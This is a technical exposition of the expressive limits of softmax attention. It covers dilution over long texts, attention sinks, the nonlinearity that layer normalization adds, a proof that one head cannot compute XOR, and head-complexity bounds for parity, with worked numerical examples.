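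The result is approximate. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) note in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* that softmax weights are never exactly 0 unless a mask excludes a position, or exactly 1 unless only one position is available. The error in the example is roughly $e^{-5}$, where 5 is the gap between the two highest scores. Doubling the scores to 20 and 10 cuts the error from 0.007 to 0.00005. By contrast, a ReLU neuron with weights of 1 computes AND exactly.

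High attention scores require large weights in $W_Q$ and $W_K$. A head with 64-entry queries divides its dot products by 8, so a score of 10 requires a dot product of 80. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove an upper bound on the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores. The bound is proportional to the lengths of the input vectors and to the largest factors by which $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can stretch a vector. Since normalization keeps the input vectors at a roughly constant length, training has to increase the weights to sharpen the attention pattern.

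### Longer texts and the default case

An ordinary text contains many more tokens. Suppose it has $n$ tokens besides the reference token, and each scores 0 unless A and B both hold for it.

| Ordinary tokens $n$ | Weight of the one matching token when A and B hold | Weight of the reference token when A fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.937 |
| 100 | 0.989 | 0.597 |
| 1,000 | 0.950 | 0.129 |
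| 10,000 | 0.685 | 0.015 |

The default case fails at much shorter lengths than copying does. With 1,000 tokens and no match, the ordinary tokens together receive 87% of the attention, so the head outputs mostly an average of their values when it should output nothing. Raising the reference token's score to 11.9 and a match's score to 16.9 brings both weights back to 0.993 at this length. At a million tokens, the scores have to be 18.8 and 23.8, so they need to grow only with the logarithm of the length.

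If the scores are bounded, dilution is unavoidable. Suppose every score lies between $m$ and $M$. The numerator of a token's weight is at most $e^M$, and each of the $n$ terms in the denominator is at least $e^m$, so no weight can exceed $e^{M-m}/n$. Veličković and colleagues extend this argument to whole transformers with a finite vocabulary. A finite vocabulary gives finitely many possible input vectors, and each layer maps a bounded set of vectors to another bounded set, so the scores stay within fixed limits at every layer. For any fixed model parameters, attention must therefore spread out as the text grows without limit. This does not rule out parameters that work up to a chosen maximum length.

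They also measured the spread in two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B and 5.8 across those of Gemma 7B, with maxima of 14.8 and 32.7. At that length, a spread of 5.7 cannot give any token a weight above about 7%, so a head with the average spread could not run the conditional copy on such a text, though some heads in these models could. They also trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head focused sharply on the right item at those sizes, but its weights became more equal as they doubled the size of the sets.

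Softmax heads need a default place to attend because their weights always sum to one. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves this for a task in which a model outputs the average of the preceding tokens at a special trigger token and zero everywhere else. If a position that must output zero gives much weight to an ordinary token, the value matrix has to map that token's content almost to zero. But the same matrix must preserve the content so that the model can average it at the trigger. The attention therefore has to go to the start token, which carries no content. The paper shows that any one-layer model with a small enough worst-case error gives the start token nearly all the weight at every non-trigger position, with probability as close to 1 as desired.

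The proof covers layers with a single head and no feed-forward part. Two heads could also produce zero by cancelling each other, although Ran-Milo trained a model with two layers and two heads per layer, and every head favoured the start token. If ReLU replaces the exponential and the head no longer divides by the sum of its scores, a single layer can solve the task exactly with no attention to the start token, so the need for a reference token comes from the division. Ran-Milo also cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token.

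### Linear and hard attention

Linear attention removes the exponential. It is called linear because the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of the square of the length. Vialard and Boufadène (2026) explain in *Sliced ReLU attention* that it results from approximating softmax for scores near zero. The simplest version replaces $e^s$ with $1 + s$ and still divides by the sum. It remains nonlinear in the input vectors because it keeps the query-key product.

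Hard attention goes to the other extreme and gives all the weight to the position with the highest score. If several positions tie, average-hard attention divides the weight equally among them, while unique-hard attention picks the leftmost or rightmost. Hard attention is the limit of softmax as the scores are multiplied by ever larger numbers. Applied to the example, with the scores of 10 and 5 unchanged, the three rules give these weights to the earlier position:

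| Rule | A and B hold | Otherwise | A and B hold, 100 ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $1 + s$ | 0.647 | 0.143 | 0.095 |
| Softmax | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.989 |
| Hard | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With linear attention, multiplying all the scores by ten raises the first figure only to 0.664, because for large scores the weights depend on ratios between scores instead of differences. This fits the evidence in *SEMA* (2025) that linear attention spreads out much faster than softmax as the number of tokens grows, and that it focuses poorly on images. The paper also discusses differential attention, which subtracts one attention pattern from another. This allows negative weights, and so outputs outside the convex hull, but the attention still spreads out.

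Attention can also work without feed-forward layers when the attention weights are computed in other ways. Vialard and Boufadène reduce the query and key to one number each and apply ReLU to the difference. They prove that a stack of such attention layers can map any $p$ sequences of $n$ distinct vectors to any $p$ targets, using at most $2p(n+1) - 1$ layers. For 10 sequences of 20 tokens, the bound is 419 layers. The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, and the bound grows with each added sequence.

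Hard attention suits proofs about exact logic, but Veličković and colleagues report that training large transformers with it tends to work poorly. Switching a trained softmax model to hard attention also causes problems when the wrong token has the highest score, because that token then receives all the weight.

Yang and colleagues study when softmax attention can imitate hard attention. They show that if the scores fall by at least $\gamma$ with every step away from the best position, the outputs of soft and hard attention differ by at most $4e^{-\gamma}$ times the largest value, whatever the length of the text. For $\gamma = 5$, that is 2.7% of the largest value. But the range of scores then grows with the length of the text, so the construction needs either position vectors that grow with the text or a scaling factor that depends on its length.

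They trace this need to a 2020 result by Michael Hahn. It concerns softmax transformers with fixed weights and bounded position vectors, whose operations on single positions cannot magnify small differences without limit. In such a transformer, changing one of $n$ tokens changes any output by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$. This limit does not hold for average-hard attention. Hahn's result also applies to transformers with feed-forward layers, as does a proof by Nowak and colleagues that softmax transformers without position vectors, computing at fixed precision from left to right, cannot recognize parity in texts of unlimited length, however many layers they have.

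### What normalization adds

Layer normalization can get around Hahn's result. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so it turns $(\delta, -\delta)$ into $(1, -1)$ for any positive $\delta$, however small. It could therefore restore a difference that attention has diluted to the order of $1/n$. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of techniques for writing algorithms into a transformer's weights, includes this use of normalization to amplify signals. In practice, the amplification is limited because implementations usually add a small constant before dividing to avoid division by zero.

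Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, describe LayerNorm's two steps geometrically. Subtracting the mean is a linear projection, while dividing by the standard deviation is nonlinear because it rescales every vector to length $\sqrt{d}$. RMSNorm, a common variant, rescales without subtracting the mean.

The rescaling alone is enough for XOR. In a construction by Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, a linear map first turns the bits $a$ and $b$ into the vector $\left((a-b)/\sqrt{2},\ 0.5\right)$. Dividing this vector by its length makes the second entry

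$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{(a-b)^2/2 + 0.25}}$$

which is 1 when the bits are equal and 0.577 when they differ. A threshold between these two numbers gives XOR. Layer normalization performs the same step on vectors with three entries.

Ni and colleagues also prove that a network of linear maps and layer normalization, with three neurons per layer, can assign any binary labels to $m$ distinct inputs. Each step takes two points with the same label, shifts them so that they lie equally far on either side of zero, and normalizes them, which gives them the same second entry and merges them. The number of layers grows in proportion to $m$. In experiments in *The Affine Divergence* (2025), networks without activation functions learned nonlinear fits through training if they contained layer normalization or something similar to RMSNorm. With no normalization, or with batch normalization, which acts linearly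 on each input, they could achieve at most a linear fit.

A transformer has less freedom than these networks because it normalizes the whole residual stream at once. This means $a - b$ has to noticeably change the length of a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, and each normalization yields only one input-dependent number per position. The attention-only models in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* also normalize each head's queries and keys. When these vectors have 64 entries and the normalization's adjustable gains are at their starting values, every score stays between −8 and 8. Training diverged when the researchers removed this query and key normalization.

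Normalization also affects which tokens a head can select. If one key is a weighted average of the others, its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so it can never be the highest. Rescaling the keys to equal length prevents this, because no point on a sphere is a weighted average of other points on it. Brody and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with only eight entries per vector. Without rescaling, between 32% and 51% of the keys in each layer could never receive the highest score, and rescaling reduced this to zero. Without mean subtraction, a small one-layer model took three times as many training steps to learn to find the most frequent token in a sequence. They found these effects mainly in small models, and they expect few keys to be weighted averages of the others in high dimensions.

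*Parallel Layer Normalization for Universal Approximation* (2025) notes that most proofs about what networks can represent leave out normalization because it makes every entry depend on all the others. *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization* (2026) examines whether a feed-forward network can still compute everything it could before when normalization is added next to an activation function. For RMSNorm, the only distortion is a rescaling that depends on the input.

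Trained language models seem to depend little on the nonlinearity of layer normalization. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, 2025) reports removing every normalization layer from all the GPT-2 models by fine-tuning them. For GPT-2 XL, the largest, the prediction loss rose by only 0.03. However, these models kept their feed-forward layers, which are also nonlinear at each position. An attention-only model has no other source of nonlinearity when it processes a single token.

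## Which decisions a single attention head can make

The head that copied a value only when A and B held had condition A at the reading position, where it could change the query. The test is harder when both conditions are at other positions, as in the model of Viswanathan and colleagues. The head in that model reads the bits from a fixed query token, so the query vector is constant and each position's score depends only on the bit at that position. The model has no normalization and no feed-forward layer.

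### A head that computes AND

Take two bits. Suppose a 0-token scores 5, a 1-token scores −5 and the query token scores 0 against itself. The query token has the value 1 and the bit tokens have the value 0, so the head's output is simply the weight of the query token:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores of the two bits.

| Input | $e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}$ | Output |
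|---|---|---|
| 00 | 296.8 | 0.003 |
| 01 or 10 | 148.4 | 0.007 |
| 11 | 0.013 | 0.987 |

A single 0 draws almost all the weight away from the query token, so a readout with threshold 0.5 computes AND. Even before the threshold, the output is within 0.013 of the correct 0 or 1, while any linear function of the two bits must be wrong by at least 0.25 on some input.

OR works the same way with the scores reversed, so that a 1-token scores 5 and a 0-token scores −5. The bit tokens now have the value 1 and the query token has the value 0, so the output is 0.013 for 00, 0.993 for 01 and 10, and 0.997 for 11.

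### Why one head cannot compute XOR

No choice of scores and values gives XOR. Write the head's output as a fraction $h(a,b) = N(a,b)/D(a,b)$, where the numerator $N$ adds up each token's value multiplied by its exponentiated score, and the denominator $D$ adds up the exponentiated scores. Every token contributes one term to each sum, and a bit's term depends only on that bit:

$$N(a,b) = N_1(a) + N_2(b) + N_q, \qquad D(a,b) = D_1(a) + D_2(b) + D_q$$

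The terms with the subscript $q$ come from the query token and never change. Now add the numerators for the inputs 00 and 11. The total contains $N_1(0)$, $N_1(1)$, $N_2(0)$, $N_2(1)$ and $N_q$ twice. The inputs 01 and 10 give exactly the same terms, so

$$N(0,0) + N(1,1) = N(0,1) + N(1,0)$$

and the same holds for $D$. Let $T$ be the total of the denominators, which is the same for both pairs. Since $N = D\,h$, dividing the equation by $T$ gives

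$$\frac{D(0,0)}{T}\,h(0,0) + \frac{D(1,1)}{T}\,h(1,1) = \frac{D(0,1)}{T}\,h(0,1) + \frac{D(1,0)}{T}\,h(1,0)$$

On each side, the two coefficients are positive and sum to one, so the left side is a point on the line segment between the outputs for 00 and 11, and the right side is a point on the segment between the outputs for 01 and 10. These segments are the convex hulls of the outputs for the "no" inputs and the "yes" inputs, and they share a point, as the two diagonals of the square do. No linear readout can therefore put the two classes on opposite sides of its threshold.

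The AND head illustrates the equation. Its outputs for 01 and 10 are both 0.0067. The denominators for 00 and 11 are 297.8 and 1.013, so on the left side the output for 00, 0.0034, gets 99.66% of the weight and the output for 11, 0.987, gets 0.34%. Their weighted average is also 0.0067.

*Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (Hsu and Xu, 2026) credits the two-bit result to Viswanathan and describes it for a head without position vectors. Such a head produces the same output for 01 and 10, and this output lies on the segment between its outputs for 00 and 11. The argument does not depend on the number of entries in the vectors or the precision of the arithmetic, so a wider head fails in the same way.

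### The exact list of decisions

The same reasoning covers any number of bits. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that one head with a linear readout can compute the linear threshold functions and no others. A language-model agent derived the theorem, and the proof checker Lean verified it.

One direction generalizes the XOR proof. Each bit contributes one value to the numerator when it is 0 and another when it is 1, so its contribution is a constant plus a multiple of the bit. After the readout, the numerator $N$ is therefore a weighted sum of the bits plus a constant, and so is the denominator $D$. The readout outputs "yes" when $N/D > \tau$. Since $D$ is always positive, this is equivalent to $N - \tau D > 0$, which compares a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold.

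For the other direction, suppose the function is true when $\theta_0 + \theta_1 x_1 + \dots + \theta_n x_n > 0$. Viswanathan and colleagues' proof leads to the following head. A 0-token and the query token each score 0, and a 1-token scores $\ln(n+2)$. The token at position $i$ has the value $\theta_i$ whichever bit it holds, and the query token has the value $(n+1)\theta_0 - \sum_i \theta_i$. The output is then

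$$\frac{\theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i x_i}{1 + \sum_i x_i}$$

which is positive exactly when the function is true.

For "A and (B or C)", a suitable sum is $2a + b + c - 2.5$. The values at the three positions are 2, 1 and 1, the query token's value is −14, and a 1-token scores $\ln 5$, so it receives five times the weight of a 0-token. When A and B hold and C does not, the output is

$$\frac{5 \cdot 2 + 5 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1 - 14}{5 + 5 + 1 + 1} = \frac{2}{12}$$

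which is above zero. When B and C hold without A, it is −2/12.

Of the 16 yes/no functions of two bits, 14 are linear threshold functions. The exceptions are XOR and its negation. The share falls to 104 of 256 for three bits and 1,882 of 65,536 for four.

A linear readout applied to a single vector containing all the bits would compute exactly the same functions, so the nonlinearity of softmax adds no decisions in this setting. The head's contribution is to bring the bits together, and softmax helps it do this. If the attention weights were constant, changing any bit from 0 to 1 would add a positive multiple of the same vector to the output. Every bit would then push the score in the same direction, and the head could not compute "A and not B".

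Softmax does improve the values that a head can write into the residual stream, as the AND head's error of 0.013 shows. But this improvement does not extend to every linear threshold function. Consider the majority of three bits, which is 1 when at least two of them are 1, and suppose a readout direction extracts a number from the head's output that should be close to this value. Averaging the numerator and denominator over all orders of the bits gives a new fraction $y_k$ that depends only on the number $k$ of 1s. It is a weighted average of outputs that should all be the same, so its error is no larger than the largest error among them. It is also a ratio of two linear functions of $k$, and every such ratio that is not constant satisfies

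$$\frac{(y_1 - y_0)(y_3 - y_2)}{(y_2 - y_0)(y_3 - y_1)} = \frac{1}{4}$$

If the outputs were close to the correct values 0, 0, 1 and 1, the left side would be close to 0. The smallest possible worst-case error is 0.25. The linear function $k/2 - 1/4$ already achieves this, so for the majority of three bits, softmax does not improve even the value the head writes.

### XOR with two heads

Adding a second head lets the layer compute XOR, because XOR is OR minus AND. One head computes OR, and the other computes AND with a minus sign in its output matrix. The layer adds their outputs at the query token.

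| Input | OR head | AND head | OR − AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 01 or 10 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.987 |
| 11 | 0.997 | 0.987 | 0.010 |

Any threshold between 0.010 and 0.987 gives the right answer. The impossibility proof does not apply to the sum because each head divides by its own denominator. The two segments share a point in each head, but the proportions that give this point differ between heads, so the points do not add up to a shared point for the combined output. Larger functions such as parity need more heads.

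### Choosing between two tokens

The XOR obstacle also appears in a task that looks more like copying than logic. *Two (Narrow) Heads Are Better Than (An Arbitrarily Wide) One* (Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues, 2026) defines the endpoint selection problem, in which the input consists of two tokens $u$ and $v$, a selector, and a fixed query token. The model must output $u$ if the selector is 1 and $v$ if it is 2. It predicts at the query token by choosing the token with the highest score. A directed graph whose vertices are the tokens has an arc from $u$ to $v$ exactly when the pair $(u, v)$ is a possible input.

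Suppose the graph contains both $(a, b)$ and $(b, a)$. The model must then get these four inputs right:

| Pair | Selector | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| $(a, b)$ | 1 | $a$ |
| $(a, b)$ | 2 | $b$ |
| $(b, a)$ | 1 | $b$ |
| $(b, a)$ | 2 | $a$ |

The correct output is the XOR of two conditions. It is $b$ when either the pair is in the order $(b, a)$ or the selector is 2, but not both, and $a$ otherwise. The pair and the selector contribute separate terms to the numerator of the head's output, so the earlier proof still applies. Let $P_{ab}$, $P_{ba}$, $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the contributions of the two orders and the two selectors to the score for $a$ minus the score for $b$, with the query token's constant contribution included in the $P$ terms. The two inputs with output $a$ require $P_{ab} + S_1 > 0$ and $P_{ba} + S_2 > 0$. The two with output $b$ require $P_{ab} + S_2 < 0$ and $P_{ba} +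 S_1 < 0$. Adding the first two inequalities gives $P_{ab} + P_{ba} + S_1 + S_2 > 0$, and adding the last two gives $P_{ab} + P_{ba} + S_1 + S_2 < 0$, which is a contradiction.

Tesfaye and colleagues extend this to every graph with a cycle, a route along arcs that returns to its starting point. If a head handled the arcs from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $c$, adding their inequalities would give the conditions for an arc from $a$ to $c$. Repeating this step shortens any cycle to two arcs, where the contradiction appears. The result holds for vectors of any size and unlimited precision.

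One head can solve the task for any graph without cycles. The vertices of such a graph can be ordered so that every arc runs from an earlier vertex to a later one. Selector 1 then means "the earlier of the two" and selector 2 means "the later of the two", so the selector token can raise the scores of early or late vertices without any information about their positions in the input. For a graph with cycles, the lowest error rate a single head can reach is half the share of arcs that must be removed to eliminate all cycles. If the graph has every arc in both directions, half the arcs must be removed, so one head can be right on at most 75% of inputs.

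Two heads solve the problem on any graph, with five entries per vector and a number of bits per entry that grows with the logarithm of the number of vertices. In Tesfaye and colleagues' construction, head 1 gives position 1 a score of 1 and head 2 gives position 2 a score of 1, compared with 0 for other tokens. A selector token contributes nothing to the output itself and affects the other tokens' weights only through the denominator of the softmax. Selector 2 has a very low score in head 2, which leaves more of that head's weight for the other tokens. The second token then has a total weight of 0.751 across the two heads, and the first has 0.687. Selector 1 has a very low score in head 1 instead, which reverses these totals.

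The trained models largely follow the theory. Tesfaye and colleagues trained attention-only models, keeping the residual connections and layer normalization that their proofs leave out. Two-head models reached 100% accuracy on graphs of 4 to 128 vertices with every arc in both directions. On the eight-vertex graph, the best one-head model got 81 of 112 inputs right, and the most that one head can get right is 84. On a sparser graph with 28 arcs, the best one-head model got 50 of 56 right, out of a possible 54. Training therefore did not find the best solution that one head can represent on either graph. This is to be expected in general, because Tesfaye and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find one-head weights with an error within a factor of 1.36 of the lowest possible, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

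### Minimum and maximum

For two bits, AND is the minimum and OR is the maximum. One head can compute both if each has its own readout. The AND head outputs 0.003 when neither bit is 1, 0.007 when one is, and 0.987 when both are, so a threshold of 0.5 gives AND and a threshold of 0.005 gives OR. XOR is true only for the middle output, which no single threshold can separate from the other two.

Serving both tasks becomes expensive when the tokens can take many values. Hsu and Xu consider lists of $n$ whole numbers from 1 to $M$. One head must produce a vector from which one linear classifier finds the smallest number in the list and another finds the largest. If the value vectors have $d$ entries with $p$ binary places and a length of at most $\ell$, they prove that

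$$d\,(1 + p + \log_2 \ell) \ge K$$

where $K$ is the smaller of $1 + \sqrt{M-1}$ and $(n-1)/2$, after rounding both down to whole numbers.

For lists of 20,001 numbers between 1 and 100 million, $K$ is 10,000. By the same measure, about 680 is enough for a head that only finds the minimum, since Hsu and Xu construct one whose value vectors have 148 whole-number entries. A small change makes it find the maximum, so two heads of this size can do a task that a single head could do only with far larger or far more precise vectors.

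The proof relies on the difficulty of detecting one small number among many larger ones. If a list contains one 3 and thousands of 8s, the classifier for the minimum has to find the 3. When the head gives larger numbers more weight, the 3 has little influence on the average, and the classifier can find it only if its value vector points in a direction that the larger numbers' vectors barely share. When the head gives smaller numbers more weight, the classifier for the maximum has the same problem finding one large number among many smaller ones. Any sequence of $M$ numbers contains a rising or falling subsequence of length about $\sqrt{M}$, by a theorem of Erdős and Szekeres. Whatever weights the head uses, about $\sqrt{M}$ of the possible tokens therefore cause this difficulty for one of the two tasks. Keeping that many vectors distinguishable takes many entries or many bits per entry.

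Unlike the XOR proof, this bound sets a price. A single head with enough entries or enough precision is not excluded.

### When one bit is at the reading position

These limits depend on the query being fixed. Hsu and Xu point out that one head can solve endpoint selection if the model reads the output at the selector token, because each selector then has its own query and can attend to the position it specifies.

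The same change gives XOR with one head. Put bit $b$ at an earlier position and bit $a$ at the reading position, and add a start token as the reference token. Suppose a bit's key is $2b - 1$, which is −1 for 0 and 1 for 1, and its query is $-L(2a - 1)$. The score of the earlier position is then

$$-L\,(2a-1)(2b-1)$$

which is $L$ when the bits differ and $-L$ when they are equal. The start token scores 0. The reading position also attends to itself, with the score $-L(2a-1)^2 = -L$, which is the same for both values of $a$. Give every bit token the value 1 and the start token the value 0. With $L = 5$:

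| $a$ | $b$ | Score of the earlier position | Score of the reading position | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 | 0.013 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | −5 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 1 | −5 | −5 | 0.013 |

The output is $(e^5 + e^{-5})/(1 + e^5 + e^{-5}) = 0.993$ when the bits differ and $2e^{-5}/(1 + 2e^{-5}) = 0.013$ when they are equal. The impossibility proof fails here because multiplying query and key puts the product of $a$ and $b$ in the earlier position's term, so that term depends on both bits instead of one.

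This gives the head a different linear threshold function for each token at the reading position. The head in the table outputs $b$ if $a$ is 0 and "not $b$" if $a$ is 1, and both are linear threshold functions of $b$. Each token at the reading position fixes the query, so the characterization by Viswanathan and colleagues still applies to the other bits. One head therefore cannot compute the parity of three bits even if it reads from one of them, because once that bit is known, the head would have to compute the XOR of the other two or its negation, neither of which is a linear threshold function.

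A second layer can provide the same advantage. If both bits start at earlier positions, a first-layer head can copy one of them to the reading position, and a second-layer head can then compute XOR as just described. The limit for a fixed query therefore applies only to a single attention step. In an ordinary language model, it applies most directly to the first layer, where the query depends only on the current token and its position.

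### Why one paper calls AND and OR unsolvable

*Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states that a single softmax head can represent any AND or OR of the kind it studies. The paper also calls AND and OR "unsolvable" for a single head on its own, but that result is about learning, so it does not contradict the AND head.

In their task, each input has $d$ random bits, and the label is the AND (or OR) of $k$ of them, where $k$ is a fixed share of $d$. The learner has to identify those $k$ bits from labelled examples. If 50 out of 100 bits matter, their AND is 1 only once in about $10^{15}$ inputs, so in a million examples every label is almost certainly 0. An example labelled 0 rules out only the sets of 50 bits that are all 1 in that example. After a million examples, all but about a billionth of the roughly $10^{29}$ candidate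 sets remain possible.

No learner can identify the relevant bits from such data, whatever its architecture. Hu and colleagues state their lower bound for any differentiable model, and their proof uses no property of attention, so it would also apply to a transformer with feed-forward layers. They measure success by whether the learner finds the relevant bits. Predicting the labels is easy, since a model that always answers 0 is wrong on about one in $10^{15}$ inputs.

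For their positive result, Hu and colleagues change the training data. They divide the relevant bits into pairs and give the model the AND of each pair as an additional target, a form of what they call teacher forcing. They prove that one step of gradient descent then gives each bit of a pair about half of the weight in one attention pattern. The output for that pair is roughly the average of its two bits, which is close to 1 only when both are 1, so a threshold can recover the AND. The attention weights in this model come from a trained matrix and do not depend on the input, so each output is a linear function of the bits. The learned solution does not use the nonlinearity that lets the AND head output its value almost exactly.

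## How many heads a logical function needs

Viswanathan and colleagues measure the difficulty of a yes/no function by its head complexity, the smallest number of heads with which one attention-only layer and a linear readout can compute it. As before, the layer processes $n$ bits, and the readout applies to the vector at a fixed query token. Constant functions have head complexity 0, all other linear threshold functions have 1, and XOR has 2.

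### One fraction per head

This definition ranges over weight matrices of every size, but the matrices drop out. As the proof for one head showed, a head's output after the readout is a ratio of two affine functions of the bits, meaning weighted sums plus a constant. With $H$ heads, the number that the readout compares with zero is

$$S(x) = c + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{N_h(x)}{D_h(x)}$$

where every $N_h$ and $D_h$ is affine and every $D_h$ is positive. The constant $c$ combines the readout's threshold with the contribution of the query token's original vector.

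The fractions are not arbitrary. The vector at position $i$ is the sum of a vector for the bit $x_i$ and a vector for the position, so changing a bit from 0 to 1 adds the same vector at every position. Since the query is constant, this change multiplies the position's exponentiated score by a factor $\alpha$ that is the same for every position. If the exponentiated score is $\rho_i$ for a 0, the weight on $x_i$ in $D_h$ is $\rho_i(\alpha - 1)$, so the weights in $D_h$ are all positive, all negative or all zero. If they are all zero, the weights in $N_h$ must also share a sign or all be zero. Otherwise the weights in $N_h$ can be anything. For example, one head cannot produce $x_1 - x_2$ with a constant denominator, but it can produce

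$$\frac{2x_1 - 2x_2}{1 + x_1 + x_2}$$

which has the same value on all four inputs.

Viswanathan and colleagues also prove the converse, that any $H$ fractions satisfying these conditions come from some layer with $H$ heads, and that four vector entries per head are enough. A function's head complexity is therefore the smallest number of such fractions whose sum, plus a constant, has the right sign on every input.

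### Parity needs one head per bit

Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, prove that $H$ heads cannot compute the parity of $H + 1$ bits. Take two heads and three bits, and suppose that $S(x)$ is positive exactly when the number of 1s is odd. Multiplying $S(x)$ by both denominators gives

$$F(x) = N_1 D_2 + N_2 D_1 + c\, D_1 D_2$$

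which has the same sign as $S(x)$ because the denominators are positive.

Each $N_h$ and $D_h$ is a sum of terms that each depend on at most one bit. Expanding $F$ therefore gives products of two such terms, and each product depends on at most two of the three bits. For example, the product of the bit 1 term in $N_1$ and the bit 3 term in $D_2$ does not depend on bit 2.

The alternating sum of $F$ over all eight inputs adds the value of $F$ when the number of 1s is even and subtracts it when the number is odd. The example monomial cancels in this sum because the inputs form four pairs that differ only in bit 2. Within each pair, the monomial has the same value for both inputs, but it is added for one and subtracted for the other. Every other monomial cancels in the same way over a bit it does not depend on, so the sum is zero.

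But if the layer computed parity, $F$ would be positive on the four odd inputs, which have a minus sign in the alternating sum, and zero or negative on the four even ones. The sum would then be negative, a contradiction. With $H$ heads, each monomial has $H$ factors and so leaves out at least one of $H + 1$ bits, and the same argument applies. For one head and two bits, it reduces to the proof that one head cannot compute XOR.

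The proof holds for vectors of any dimension and arithmetic of any precision, even if every combination of token and position has its own unrelated vector.

### Parity of three bits with three heads

A matching construction computes the parity of $n$ bits with $n$ heads. Let $k$ be the number of 1s. For three bits, the polynomial $(k - 0.5)(k - 1.5)(k - 2.5)$ changes sign between each pair of neighbouring values of $k$. It is negative at 0, positive at 1, negative at 2 and positive at 3. Dividing it by $(k+1)(k+2)(k+3)$, which is always positive, preserves these signs and allows the result to be split into partial fractions:

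$$\frac{(k-0.5)(k-1.5)(k-2.5)}{(k+1)(k+2)(k+3)} = 1 - \frac{6.5625}{k+1} + \frac{39.375}{k+2} - \frac{43.3125}{k+3}$$

Each fraction is the output of one head. In Rajaraman and colleagues' construction, the query token gets a score so low that its weight is negligible. For the denominator $k + j$, a 0-token gets an unnormalized weight of $j/3$ and a 1-token gets $1 + j/3$. The weights of three tokens then add up to

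$$(3 - k)\,\frac{j}{3} + k\left(1 + \frac{j}{3}\right) = k + j$$

A 1-token gets 4 times the weight of a 0-token in head 1, 2.5 times in head 2 and 2 times in head 3. In head 1, a 0-token has the value −6.5625 and a 1-token has a quarter of that, −1.6406, so every token adds the same amount to the numerator, which stays at −6.5625 whatever the bits are.

| Number of 1s | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Sum of heads |
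|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.5625 | 19.6875 | −14.4375 | −1.3125 |
| 1 | −3.2813 | 13.1250 | −10.8281 | −0.9844 |
| 2 | −2.1875 | 9.8438 | −8.6625 | −1.0062 |
| 3 | −1.6406 | 7.8750 | −7.2188 | −0.9844 |

The sum is above −1 exactly when the number of 1s is odd, so a readout with threshold −1 computes parity.

The heads' outputs almost cancel. With two 1s in the input, the sum misses the threshold by only 0.006, though head 2 alone contributes almost 10. For ten bits, the same construction has head outputs of more than a million and a smallest margin of about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but ordinary floating-point arithmetic might be too imprecise to give the right answer, and the proof gives no reason to think that training would find such weights.

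### Why width cannot replace heads

Together the two results give an exact hierarchy, in which each additional head lets the layer compute parity on one more bit. Wider heads do not help, since Rajaraman and colleagues show that any function computable with $H$ heads is computable with vectors of at most $2H + 1$ entries and rational weights of limited length. Their bound on that length is exponential in roughly the number of heads times the number of bits, so infinite precision is unnecessary, but the weights may still be too long to be practical.

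The alternating sum also applies to tasks that contain a hidden parity problem. In one version of endpoint selection, the parity of $m$ selector bits determines which of two tokens to output, which takes exactly $m + 1$ heads. In the $m$-hop induction task, the model finds the last earlier occurrence of the current token, moves to the token after it, and does this $m$ times. A single layer needs at least $m$ heads for this task, while the known constructions use a number of heads exponential in $m$.

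Separate heads are also useful when the keys and values stay fixed and the query varies. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Fusion of Softmax Attention Heads Can Require Exponentially Many Atoms*, consider $d$ heads that each have two key-value entries and respond to their own coordinate of the query. A single head needs $2^d$ entries to reproduce the sum of their outputs exactly. For example, replacing twelve heads, which have 24 entries in total, requires one head with 4,096. If the query can be arbitrarily large, the single head needs just as many entries even when any fixed error below 0.5 is allowed. If the queries are bounded, far fewer entries can give a good approximation, so the result is mainly about exact replacement.

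### Threshold degree

Clearing denominators for a layer with $H$ heads gives a polynomial of degree at most $H$ that is positive exactly when the layer's answer is yes. The threshold degree of a yes/no function is the lowest degree of any polynomial whose sign gives the function's answer on every input, so head complexity is at least the threshold degree. Nonconstant linear threshold functions have threshold degree 1. XOR has threshold degree 2, since $a + b - 2ab - 0.5$ has the right signs and no affine function does. The parity of $n$ bits has threshold degree $n$.

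This bound is not always tight. Viswanathan and colleagues give a function of ten bits, $a_1, \dots, a_5$ and $b_1, \dots, b_5$, with threshold degree 2 that needs at least three heads. Let $s_i = 1 - 2a_i$ and $t_i = 1 - 2b_i$, so that a 0 becomes 1 and a 1 becomes −1. The function is true when

$$Q = \Big(\sum_i s_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j t_j\Big) - 3\sum_i s_i t_i > 0$$

$Q$ has degree two and is never zero. When exactly one of the $b$ bits is 1, say $b_j$, $Q$ simplifies to $6 s_j$, so the answer depends only on $a_j$. The $b$ bits then select which $a$ bit determines the answer.

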